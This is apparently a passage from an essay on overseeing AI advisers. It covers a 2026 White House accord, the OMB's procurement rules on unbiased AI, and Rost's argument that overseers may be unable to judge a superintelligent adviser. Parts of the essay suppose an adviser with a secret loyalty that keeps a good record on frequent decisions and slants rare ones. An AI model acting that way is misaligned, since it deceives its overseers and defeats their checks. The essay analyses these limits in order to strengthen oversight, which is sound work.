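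The White House accord is broader but weaker. Trump and six AI companies signed it in September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agreed to control its models' risks, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside evaluator and give an independent board committee oversight of the process. The controls focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. They also cover alignment, whether a model's behaviour matches its intended aims, so an evaluator might discover a secret loyalty. But the accord doesn't set a common testing method or auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

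The most direct check on slanted advice is in the US government's rules for buying language models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new contracts to include two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An agency can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The agency may ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests, but it doesn't have to.

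These rules don't apply to national security systems, which probably excludes Maven. They also don't mention commercial bias, such as a preference for the developer's business partners, although the truth-seeking principle might cover some cases. The rules also give the government some influence of its own. They stem from an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and officials who decide what counts as ideology could pressure a developer that sells the same model to other customers.

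It is unclear how strictly agencies apply the rules. FedScoop reports that in February 2026 more than 30 civic groups told the budget office in a letter that Grok's failures were incompatible with the government's own requirements. Several departments were still using Grok in October. They may have had a defense, since the business version of Grok gave much more neutral answers than the public one in the New York Times's test.

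### Overseers who understand less than the adviser

All of these safeguards depend on someone being able to recognise bad advice. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that oversight has always relied on a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. A legislature can let a central bank set interest rates because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. If a superintelligence understood the legislators far better than they understood it, they could lose the ability to monitor it or judge its performance, and they might not know when to take the power back.

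Rost tests an imagined superintelligence with limited governing powers against six conditions, including accountability and the ability to correct it. It fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, by limiting the system's powers and holding up under stress. The other two are harder to fix, because citizens couldn't follow the reasons for the system's decisions or effectively contest its power. Rost adds that safeguards which normally work independently would weaken together, since courts, legislatures and auditors would all be unable to understand those reasons.

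An adviser has no right to decide, so officials can refuse its advice without contesting its authority. But being able to refuse matters less if they can't tell when they should.

One reply is that people can judge results without understanding the reasoning. Rost discusses a version from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need only assess its track record, but must be able to do so independently.

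Checking an adviser's track record works well for frequent decisions with quick results. An adviser that is right 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten decisions right, so ten decisions are too few to reliably distinguish it from one that is right 90% of the time. Its chance of getting at least 90 out of 100 right is only 0.6%. A city makes hundreds of decisions about bus timetables, but it may choose a site for only one new district in a generation. A good record on timetables also doesn't rule out a secret loyalty that affects only the choice of site.

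Rival advisers could also criticise each other. Suppose one adviser recommends a bridge design and another warns that it will crack. An official who can't follow either calculation could ask them to narrow their disagreement to something an inspector can test, such as the strength of a particular weld. She would then only need to understand the test. If they can't find one, she may believe the more persuasive adviser. The advisers could also share an error and so never disagree about it.

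Rost's argument is therefore weakest where people can check the outcome or a crucial fact, and strongest for rare decisions whose effects take decades to appear. A city could let an adviser set bus timetables after a year of good results, because passengers would soon notice a mistake. It would have much more reason to keep its own planners to choose the site of a new district.
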